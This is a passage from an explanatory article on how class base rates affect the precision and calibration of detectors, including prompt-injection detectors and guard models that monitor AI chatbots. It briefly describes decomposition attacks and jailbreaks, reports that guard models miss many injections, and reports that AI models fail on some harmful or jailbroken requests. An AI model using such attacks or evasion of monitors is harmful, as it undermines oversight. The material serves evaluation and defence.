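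At these rates, if only 1% of inputs were attacks and the benign inputs resembled those in the main test set, about 45% of the detector's alarms would be real. If a tenth of the benign inputs resembled the public security prompts instead, that share would fall to about 19%. As Shire and Kim say, predicting the false alarm rate in use requires knowing how often such language appears in real inputs.

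Weighting the types equally also assumes an artificial population in which attackers use all six equally often, so the average over types is no better a forecast than the average over cases. Reporting the share caught for each type is more useful, because attackers can switch to whichever type gets through.

### Two pitfalls in security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten common mistakes, two of which concern class shares. One is reporting an unsuitable measure, such as accuracy on imbalanced data. The other is the base-rate fallacy, which can mislead readers even when the measure is sound. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found unsuitable measures, at least in part, in more than half. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the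 base-rate fallacy is frequent in the field.

Balanced accuracy makes poor performance on the rare class easier to see. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector called Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. The share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, because the first version had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, while balanced accuracy, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 98% to 92%.

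A balanced set overstates the precision a detector will have when attacks are rare. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. On a balanced set, 99% of its alarms are real. With 100 benign inputs for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones.

Tolay's detectors show how much a balanced set can conceal. The last column gives their precision if only 1% of the same kinds of traffic were attacks:

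| Detector | Accuracy, balanced set | Precision, balanced set | Precision at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.1% | 72.9% | 2.6% |
| Decision tree | 98.1% | 99.0% | 50% |
| XGBoost | 98.4% | 99.5% | 68% |
| Random forest | 98.4% | 99.8% | 81% |

On the balanced set, the precision of the last three detectors differs by less than one percentage point. If attacks made up 1% of the test set, half of the decision tree's alarms would be false, compared with a fifth of the random forest's.

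*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* reports on a competition to detect early oesophageal cancer, which scored the same systems on a test set with 12% cancer images and on samples with 100 normal images for each cancer image. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cancers, the winner's precision fell from 32% on the full set to 3.5% on the samples. The 32% figure implies a false alarm rate of about 27%, so on equal numbers of cancer and normal images, precision would be about 77% and balanced accuracy 0.82. The organisers warn that even balanced accuracy can overstate a system's clinical usefulness. The mixture also changed the AUPRC ranking, with one team scoring best on the full set and another having the best median on the 100-to-1 samples.

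Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall to avoid the base-rate fallacy, but they warn that both can mislead if the test set contains too many rare cases. They suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for such sets. This advice is doubtful because the MCC also changes with the class ratio. For their own example, it is 0.98 on a balanced set and 0.70 with 100 benign inputs for every attack.

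### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Balanced accuracy also sets how much a missed attack counts relative to a false alarm. In the example, a missed attack lowers it by 1/200 and a false alarm by 1/19,800, so one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. At the site Axelsson imagined, where 1 event in 50,000 was an intrusion, a miss would count as much as about 50,000 false alarms. This ratio depends entirely on how rare attacks are, even though rarity doesn't change the harm an attack does.

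Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a "judge", a classifier that checks AI models' answers for rule violations. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 answers are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but B scores higher on accuracy and F1, even though the researchers call B the wrong choice.

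Someone who reviews every flagged answer would find 16 more violations with A but would also have to check 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. That may well be worthwhile. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were a violation, there would be about 360 more false alarms for each extra violation, and balanced accuracy would still favour A by the same margin.

Collot and colleagues have a different use in mind: comparing how often two AI models break the rules. If the models' true violation rates differ by Δ, the rates a judge measures differ by *J*Δ on average, where *J* is the share of violations caught minus the false alarm rate. A judge with a higher *J* therefore shrinks the difference less. But false alarms add random noise to the measured rates. When violations are at about 1%, the measured difference is 25% larger with judge A than with judge B, but the noise is 32% larger.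 Judge B would therefore be slightly better even for this comparison.

In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The researchers drew the share of violations caught and the false alarm rate at random between 0% and 100%, and the violation rate between 1% and 50%. Few of the simulations therefore resemble the case of a good judge looking for something very rare.

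Godau and colleagues prefer a measure that states both assumptions openly. For two classes, their *expected cost* is

$$\text{cost}=\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}\times\text{miss rate}+(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{alarm}}\times\text{false alarm rate}$$

The tester measures the two error rates on the test set, whatever its mix of classes, and takes the base rate π and the cost of each kind of error from the setting where the classifier will be used. With a base rate of one half and both costs set to 1, the expected cost is one minus the balanced accuracy.

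If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the invented detector's errors on 10,000 inputs, 1% of them attacks, do as much harm as 650 false alarms. Passing every input would do as much harm as 1,000. If only 0.1% of the inputs are attacks, the detector's errors are equivalent to about 110 false alarms and passing everything is equivalent to 100, so an operator would do better to switch the detector off. Its balanced accuracy is 0.70 in both cases.

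## How can a score be corrected for a different base rate?

An operator who moves a calibrated detector to a place with a different base rate can recalculate its scores without retraining it. If only the class shares have changed, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule stays the same, so *prior correction* only has to replace the old base-rate odds with the new ones. If the old base rate is π and the new one is π′, a score *s* becomes *s*′, where

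$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The correction converts the score to odds, multiplies them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, and converts the result back to a probability. With more than two classes, it multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The recalibrated version of the invented detector is correct at a base rate of 1%. Moving it to 50% changes the base-rate odds from 1/99 to 1, so every score's odds grow by a factor of 99:

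| Group | Score at 1% | Odds | Odds × 99 | Score at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed inputs | 0.00605 | 0.0061 | 0.603 | 0.376 |
| Alarms | 0.444 | 0.80 | 79.2 | 0.988 |

Each group's new score equals its share of attacks when both classes have equal weight, so the balanced ECE falls from 0.405 to 0. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC is still 0.70.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proved the rule for two classes and stressed that it applies to true probabilities. If the old scores were wrong, the new ones will be too. The original detector gives the passed inputs a score of 0.002, which prior correction raises to 0.166, but the correct value is 0.376. The odds are a third of what they should be both before and after correction, but the gap in probability grows from 0.004 to 0.21. An error that barely affects the pooled ECE at a base rate of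 1% can therefore become serious when attacks are common.

### Why temperature scaling can't do it

Prior correction adds the same number to every logit, here ln 99, or about 4.6. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so it can't move a score across 0.5. It therefore can't make this correction, because both of the recalibrated detector's scores are below 0.5 and the score for alarms has to rise to 0.988.

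The temperature with the lowest log loss on the balanced data is about 10.6. It moves the score for passed inputs to 0.38, which is about right, and the score for alarms to 0.49, which is far too low. The ECE on the balanced data is still 0.10.

*Affine scaling* does both jobs at once by dividing the logits by a temperature *T* and adding a constant *b*:

$$z'=\frac{z}{T}+b$$

With two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling, an older method of fitting a logistic curve to a classifier's outputs. A developer chooses *T* and *b* to minimise log loss on labelled cases. To adjust for a new base rate, the developer weights each case by its class's new share divided by its old share. For the original detector, *T* = 1.88 and *b* = 2.80 turn 0.002 and 0.95 into exactly 0.376 and 0.988, but only because two parameters can always be chosen to match two scores.

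The constant can matter even when the base rate stays the same. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) calibrated networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After temperature scaling, the average predicted share of each class still differed systematically from its true share. Adding a constant for each class greatly reduced the difference. But a constant alone may not be enough. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026), which uses the same dataset, both rescales and shifts the probabilities because the network was miscalibrated even without a change in the class shares.

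### Thirty medical tasks

Godau and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of the correction, using networks trained with balanced sampling on 30 medical image tasks. Without correction, the networks became less well calibrated as the classes in the test set grew more unequal, up to a ratio of 10 to 1. The researchers compared the uncorrected scores with temperature scaling and affine scaling, each with and without weights for the new class shares.

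The calibration error still grew with temperature scaling. Only weighted affine scaling kept it close to zero throughout. In the 24 two-class tasks, weighted affine scaling lowered the expected cost by 25% on average compared with no recalibration. All errors had the same cost, so the networks made about a quarter fewer mistakes. However, correcting for a lower base rate reduces the rarer class's scores. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this removes false alarms but cannot reduce the number of missed rare cases, and may increase it.

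The method needed only an estimate of the class shares in the new setting, not labelled images from it. It still worked when the researchers added random errors to those estimates. However, at a ratio of 10 to 1, the rarer of two classes still makes up 9% of cases. An error of one percentage point is small compared with 9% but would double a base rate of 1%.

Few researchers make such a correction. Among 53 publications that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three-quarters did not explain how scores were converted into predicted classes, which probably means the researchers chose the class with the highest score.

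### Estimating an unknown base rate

An operator often has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, compared two ways of estimating the base rate from such data in 2002. The older one starts from the share of inputs that the detector flags, *q*. If the detector catches a share *h* of the attacks and has a false alarm rate *f*, then *q* = π*h* + (1 − π)*f*, and solving for the base rate gives

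$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

The invented detector catches 40% of attacks and flags 0.505% of benign inputs. If it flags 248 of 10,000 inputs at a new site, the estimated base rate of attacks there is (0.0248 − 0.00505) / (0.40 − 0.00505), or 5%.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a second method, based on the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm, which uses the scores instead of the verdicts:

1. Start with the old base rate.
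2. Correct every new score for the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the recalibrated detector at the same site, the estimate rises from 1% to 1.7%, 2.4% and 3.1%, and eventually settles at 5%. The two methods agree here because the detector gives only two scores. When scores vary more, EM can use differences between inputs that the detector classified the same way.

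Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on 500 artificial cases of each class and tested them on sets with other class shares. Where the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the older method 18.1%. Both estimates were biased towards the training share of 50%. Correcting with EM still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achievable with the true share. On real diabetes data with a true share of 20%, EM estimated 24.8% and raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% with the true share.

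Errors of that size matter more when the base rate is lower. Estimating a 10% base rate as 14.7% makes all the corrected odds 1.6 times too high. Overestimating a 1% base rate by the same 4.7 percentage points would make them six times too high.

EM also depends on calibrated scores. With the original detector's scores of 0.002 and 0.95, EM estimates a base rate of 3% at the new site instead of 5%. Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrated their networks first, using a single temperature and a constant for each class. On three sets of everyday images and one of eye scans, calibration followed by EM did better than two newer methods that use a table of predicted and true classes. They also proved that the likelihood EM maximises has no false peaks, so EM can't get stuck at a poor answer.

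Their other improvement is to use the average calibrated score on held-out data as the old base rate in the formula. Suppose the scores average 1.2% on held-out data of which 1% are attacks. If the operator enters 1%, EM will estimate a different base rate even when the traffic hasn't changed. Entering 1.2% avoids this.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer method that needs a weaker form of calibration. It counts the predicted classes of the most confident cases, then works through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correcting each one with the counts so far. It consistently beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. But it assumes that confident predictions are almost always right and that they represent all the classes. The invented detector's most confident predictions are all benign, so the count would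 start with no attacks. Prior correction for a base rate of zero would then turn every remaining score into zero, and the method would estimate that there are no attacks.

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a follow-up by the same image-analysis team, reports that on the same 30 tasks, class shares can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data. The share of a very rare class is harder to estimate because the estimate depends on error rates that the developer measured on few cases. The invented detector caught 40 of 100 attacks, so with 95% confidence it catches between 30% and 50% of them. With similar uncertainty in the false alarm rate and in the 248 alarms, the base rate at the new site could be from about 3% to 8%.

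Ignoring uncertainty in the estimated class shares can invalidate guarantees that rely on them. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, simulated prediction sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time after a change in class shares. With only 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, sets built from a single best estimate contained it much less often than that. Their method finds every combination of class shares compatible with the measured error rates, within their margins of error. Its ranges for the class shares are never wider than those of an earlier method, and its prediction sets were smaller.

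### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Once a score has been corrected, the costs of the two kinds of error determine the threshold. If correct verdicts cost nothing, flagging an input that has a probability *p* of being an attack is cheaper than passing it when (1 − *p*) · *C*alarm is less than *p* · *C*miss, which means whenever *p* is above

$$t=\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

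where *r* is the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. If *r* is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091.

The costs can differ from one input to the next. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in customer annoyance, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

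The threshold for corrected scores does not depend on the base rate because the scores already account for it. An operator can instead leave the scores unchanged and move the threshold. If a detector is calibrated for a base rate of 50% but used where the base rate is 1%, the operator must multiply the threshold's odds by 99. Odds of 0.1 then become 9.9, which raises the threshold from 0.091 to 0.908.

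Some decisions need only a very rough estimate of the base rate. With *r* = 10, the recalibrated detector's alarms are worth flagging if the base rate is above about 0.13%, and the inputs it passes are worth flagging too if the base rate is above about 14%. Between those limits, it is best to flag the alarms and pass the rest, so confusing 1% with 5% would not change any decision. The error would still matter to anyone who reads the scores as probabilities.

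Flores and colleagues point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a classifier used at a single threshold *t* supports the best decisions as long as its scores fall on the correct side of *t*, even if they are otherwise badly wrong. If the base rate is uncertain, the scores have to be reliable over a wider range.

People often disagree about how bad a miss is, so it helps to compare detectors at several thresholds. *Decision curve analysis*, which is standard in clinical prediction, plots the *net benefit* at each one:

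$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{hits}}{N}-\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor is the cost of a false alarm in missed attacks, so the result is in units of attacks caught. Passing everything has a net benefit of 0. These are the values for the 10,000-input example, multiplied by 10,000:

| Threshold | Harm of one miss, in false alarms | Flag everything | Original detector | Recalibrated detector |
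|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 199 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.091 | 10 | −890 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | −14,750 | −35 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.005, the recalibrated detector flags everything, while the original still lets 60 attacks through. At 0.6, the original still raises alarms because it scores those cases too high, and these alarms do more harm than good.

### When the cases change as well as their shares

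Prior correction assumes that the cases within each class stay the same. Flores and colleagues explain that this is plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. An outbreak makes the disease more common but doesn't change its symptoms. The assumption usually fails when the features cause the class. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure, and a hospital has more heart attacks because its patients are older. The model's scores already reflect the patients' age, so prior correction would count age twice.

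A change in the benign inputs can be just as misleading. Suppose the base rate stays at 1%, but new office software doubles the false alarms from 50 to 100. The detector now flags 140 of 10,000 inputs, and the formula based on the flagged share gives a base rate of 2.3%. Prior correction would raise the alarms' score from 0.44 to 0.65, although the share that are real attacks has fallen to 29%. Without labels, the operator can't tell from the number of alarms whether attacks or false alarms have increased.

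Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, tested what happens to calibration when the attacks change. The study used logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, none of them neural networks, on two public collections of simulated network traffic. The official test file of the first, NSL-KDD, contains 17 types of attack that do not occur in its training file. The second, UNSW-NB15, has the same attack categories in both files. The table gives the lowest and highest calibration error of the three models, computed from confidence and accuracy:

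| Collection | Test cases held out from the training file | Official test file |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (new attack types) | 0.000 to 0.007 | 0.170 to 0.209 |
| UNSW-NB15 (same categories) | 0.011 to 0.030 | 0.025 to 0.068 |

On NSL-KDD, XGBoost caught only 8% of remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and confidently labelled many unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic. The size of the shift between training and test data does not seem to explain the difference between the collections. A classifier trained to tell each training file from its test file had an AUROC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15. The collections can differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of new attack types.

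Alalawi therefore removed one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data. The detector still caught at least 98% of the attacks in each of six of the seven families tested. The exception was "fuzzers", which send a program random input to find flaws, and the share of these caught fell from 90% to 40%. Fuzzers were also the hardest family to tell from benign traffic, so new attacks may be most dangerous when they look ordinary. After recalibration on labelled data that included fuzzers, the detector caught only 34% of them.

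Recalibrating on cases from the old distribution did not fix the scores on NSL-KDD either. Temperature scaling left XGBoost's error at 0.208 and raised the random forest's from 0.170 to 0.205. Labelled cases from the official test file worked much better. With 100 such cases, isotonic regression cut XGBoost's error from 0.206 to 0.047, and adding thousands more lowered it only to between 0.03 and 0.04. With the largest sample (5,636 cases), the model caught 55% of the remote-to-local attacks instead of 8%.

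Most of the saving came from moving the threshold. With a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, using XGBoost's uncorrected scores at the threshold of 1/11 led to an average cost per record equal to that of 1.65 false alarms. Flagging every record would have cost only about 0.43, because 43% of the records were benign. Recalibration lowered the cost to 0.13. Choosing a new threshold for the old scores, using the same labelled cases, lowered it by the same amount. For the random forest, the new threshold led to a lower cost than recalibration, at 0.11 compared with 0.18.

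A hundred labels may be far too few when attacks are rare. In Alalawi's samples, 57 of the 100 labelled cases were attacks. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 would contain about one attack, and an operator would have to label about 5,700 inputs to find 57. Even with that many attacks, Alalawi's samples contained only four to eight of the 17 new attack types, so the lower average error does not show that the scores became reliable for the missing types.

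## At what base rates do safety classifiers for AI systems work?

Researchers usually test guard models on test sets in which about half the cases are harmful. In ordinary chatbot conversations, most kinds of harm seem to occur in fewer than 1 case in 100. A miss rate measured on one of these test sets can still hold in deployment, but the precision and calibration can't.

### Benchmarks and real conversations

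*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) has a typical mix of harmful and benign cases. It contains records of AI agents at work, some of them under attack. Its main set for decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, has 582 harmful records and 583 benign ones. Its prompt-injection set has 1,881 harmful records and 947 benign ones, so two-thirds are harmful. Image collections are similar. UnsafeBench's test set is 38% unsafe, and HoliSafe-Bench is 43% unsafe. Among the prompt-injection tests described earlier, Shire and Kim's main test set was 53% attacks, and Lan and colleagues' collection was 88%.

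A test set with a larger share of harmful cases than real traffic is a sensible way to measure misses, because a random sample of real traffic would contain hardly any harmful cases. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is rare outside benchmarks, so they report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false alarm rate and leave out F1 because it depends on the base rate.

WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, provides some evidence about real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives its share of sexual content as 5.93%, violence and extremism as 0.79%, hate and toxicity as 0.14%, and self-harm as 0.05%. Well-known jailbreak patterns, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training, appear in 9,845 of 1,039,785 interactions, or 0.9%. That count leaves out jailbreaks with unfamiliar wording.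 Yu and colleagues also warn of sampling bias, since people whose conversations end up in a public collection may not be typical users.

AI companies can see all of their own traffic, but outsiders can't check it. According to Lee (*Inference-Layer Security*, 2026), no public labelled dataset of adversarial use exists, and companies have good reasons not to release one. Releasing one would reveal how many attacks got through, create legal exposure, and show attackers which behaviour gets them caught. Lee instead simulated the traffic of an imaginary company, after assuming that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions on such a platform are malicious. That range is a guess rather than a measured base rate.

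The simulation shows why a company may struggle to measure its own base rate. Lee's detector had an AUPRC of 0.993 when judged against the true labels, but only 0.313 when judged against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a safety team would have.

Counting flagged conversations is not a reliable way to estimate how many are harmful. Suppose a guard model catches 83% of harmful conversations and flags 10% of benign ones. It flags 10.7% of all conversations if 1% are harmful, and 10.1% if 0.1% are. A tenfold difference in the amount of harm changes the share of conversations flagged by less than one percentage point, and a small error in the assumed false alarm rate could easily hide that change.

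### What is a flag worth?

Those two rates are close to what Pramod and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta. They also tested Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. They set each threshold so that the model flagged at most 10% of benign records. The last three columns give the precision that follows at three base rates, assuming a false alarm rate of exactly 10%:

| Guard model and attack | Share caught | Precision, 50% harmful | Precision, 1% harmful | Precision, 0.1% harmful |
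|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, decomposition | 83% | 89% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, decomposition | 69% | 87% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, injection | 49% | 83% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, injection | 24% | 71% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

If 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, Llama Guard 4 catches 83 of them and also flags 990 benign ones. If only 10 are harmful, it catches about 8 and flags 999 benign ones.

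Neither guard model has a category for prompt injection, which may partly explain why they catch fewer injections than decomposition attacks. When Pramod and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 4's built-in list of harms with one written for the benchmark, the share of decomposition attacks it caught rose from 83% to 90%, but the share of injections rose only from 49% to 52%. As in Axelsson's example, catching more attacks hardly improves precision. At a base rate of 1%, the new list raises precision from 7.8% to 8.3% for decomposition attacks. For half of its flags to be real, Llama Guard 4 would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8% at that base rate, or about 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%, without missing any more attacks.

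An operator would probably choose a stricter threshold than this one and accept more misses. That trade-off is how the hypothetical detector reaches a precision of 44%.

Whether a precision of 8% is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system blocks every flagged conversation, it blocks about 12 harmless ones for each harmful one. If a flag instead triggers a second, slower and more careful classifier, that classifier works at a base rate of 8% instead of 1%. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would raise precision to 41%, and the pair would catch 70% of harmful conversations. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because the two classifiers will often wrongly flag the same harmless conversations.

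### Weighting failures by how often each harm occurs

Base rates also matter when researchers test the AI model itself. A safety benchmark usually reports how often a model refuses harmful requests, and gives rare and common kinds of harm similar attention. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying each failure rate by the share of real queries that involve that kind of harm:

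$$\text{weighted failure rate}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of real queries}$$

They call the result a "calibrated frequency", although it has nothing to do with whether a classifier's scores match observed frequencies. Their example takes refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and shares from WildChat. These are the figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024:

| Kind of harm | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
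|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model refuses violent and sexual requests about equally often, but the estimate for sexual content is nearly ten times as high because people request it more often. The paper's main-text table swaps the refusal rates and results for the two categories, but the appendix lists them correctly.

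Yu and colleagues say that the weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one kind of harm, but the ranking can reverse when the kinds are added together. Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average over these four kinds, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%. Yet the weighted rates add up to about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries for Opus and 1,370 for Llama. Opus refused more requests about self-harm, hate and violence, but sexual content dominates the total, and Llama refused 80% of those requests while Opus refused 69%.

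Because the weighting counts failures and ignores how harmful each one is, hardly anyone would conclude from this result that Opus is the more dangerous model. For Claude 3 Haiku, a failure on self-harm would have to be about 1,000 times as harmful as a failure on sexual content for the two categories to contribute equally to total harm. Yu and colleagues recognise that the weighting omits severity and that some harms grow faster than the number of failures. The method also assumes that a model fails as often on real queries as on benchmark prompts in the same category, which is doubtful if the benchmark prompts are more clearly harmful.

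A second example adds severity by estimating what copyright violations might cost a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year:

1. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests placed inside known jailbreak prompts.
2. About 1% of real queries use such jailbreaks.
3. About 0.2% of alleged infringements end in a lawsuit, judging by 3,944 US cases and roughly 2 million takedown notices a year.
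4. A typical award of damages is $31,591.

Multiplying everything gives roughly $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The second step is the weakest because it assumes that all jailbreaks concern copyright, and nobody knows the true share. If only 1 in 100 does, the estimate falls to $140. The fourth step probably makes the estimate too low. It uses a typical award averaged on a logarithmic scale, and a few very large awards pull the ordinary average far above that. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper gives, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high. Yu and colleagues present the figure as an illustration of the method, and it shouldn't be used for anything more.

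They also applied the idea to teenagers in crisis. They started from an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice, assumed how often they do so, and used a health survey to estimate how common each problem is. Nobody counted the conversations, so these are estimates of exposure. For suicide attempts that cause injury, the potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, though both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The difference comes from the assumed audiences, 59% of users for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better. The total might help a regulator decide which product to examine first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate per conversation.

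### Are guard models calibrated?

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on seven test sets, including their own model, LLaDA-Guard. Six of the sets mix harmful and harmless cases. The seventh, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The last column leaves PHTest out of the average:

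| Guard model | Average ECE, all seven sets | Average ECE, six mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.089 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.192 |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) with or without PHTest, but Llama Guard 3 falls from second place to fifth when PHTest is removed. On a set with no harmful cases, a model that calls everything harmless with full confidence has an ECE of 0, so assigning low probabilities of harm improves a model's score. The averages also hide large differences between sets that mix harmful and harmless cases. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 0.025 on one set of chatbot responses and 0.266 on another, BeaverTails.

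LLaDA-Guard's design shows why a low ECE on these sets may not carry over to real traffic. The model tries to reconstruct the text twice, once under the label "unsafe" and once under "safe", and measures how much better the "unsafe" label explains it. This estimates the likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues convert the ratio to a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless cases are equally common. At a base rate of 1%, even a perfect likelihood ratio would then give scores that are far too high and need prior correction. Lek and colleagues note that the mix in real use is often unknown, and they keep the usual threshold of 0.5.

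Another measure is the share of all test cases that each model got wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard did well on this too, while Qwen3Guard made many more such errors. But adding easy benign prompts would lower this share for every model, as it does for pooled ECE. Counting only confident misses and dividing by the number of harmful cases would avoid that.

Attempts to improve the scores have had limited success. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give the same score to different wordings of a text, and reports cutting ECE by 35–40% for Llama Guard models. With two versions of the method, Llama Guard 3 8B still had errors of 0.23 and 0.25 on BeaverTails. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. On 13 datasets not used in training, even the best combination had an average ECE of 0.206.

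### When ECE picks a different winner

None of these comparisons varied the base rate, but Weng, Li and Martin (2026) did in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, using seven models that read both images and text. They asked each model whether an input was safe, using 15 wordings of the question, and took the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score. Scores for the same input varied widely with the wording, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the test set.

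Weng and colleagues then compared two ways of getting a score: using the single wording that had the lowest log loss on training data, or averaging all 15. With seven models and two test sets, that made 14 comparisons. They repeated these after reweighting the test sets to make 25%, 10% and 5% of the cases unsafe, without changing any score:

| Unsafe share | Average clearly better by log loss | Average clearly better by ECE | Single wording clearly better by ECE |
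|---|---|---|---|
| Original (38% or 43%) | 13 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| 25% | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 10% | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 5% | 12 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Averaging lowered the log loss at almost every mixture of safe and unsafe cases, but whether it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) sometimes depended on the mixture. With Llama 3.2 on HoliSafe-Bench, averaging lowered the ECE by 0.200 at the original mixture and raised it by 0.066 when 5% of the cases were unsafe. With a Qwen model on UnsafeBench, averaging raised the ECE at the original mixture and lowered it when 5% of the cases were unsafe.

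This is probably because reweighting makes uncorrected scores too high, so ECE is increasingly better for whichever method gives safe inputs the lowest scores. The experiment shows what would happen if an operator moved a filter to safer traffic without adjusting it, but not which method would be better after prior correction.

ECE was a poor guide even at the original mixtures. A constant score of 0.403, the unsafe share of the training data, had a lower average ECE than the 15-wording average on both test sets. The constant's log loss was worse on UnsafeBench (0.666 against 0.624) but better on HoliSafe-Bench (0.685 against 0.743).

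The study also found that, for a typical wording, the share of errors made with more than 90% confidence ranged from 7.9% to 94.5%. A fixed rule such as "send anything below 90% confidence to a person" would therefore catch nearly all the mistakes in one case and almost none in another.

False alarm rates didn't transfer reliably between datasets either. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of safe training inputs from UnsafeBench. On HoliSafe-Bench, every method they tried, including the calibrated ones, had an average false alarm rate above 5%. An operator who used the original 5% to predict precision would have overestimated it.

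### Tests made hard on purpose

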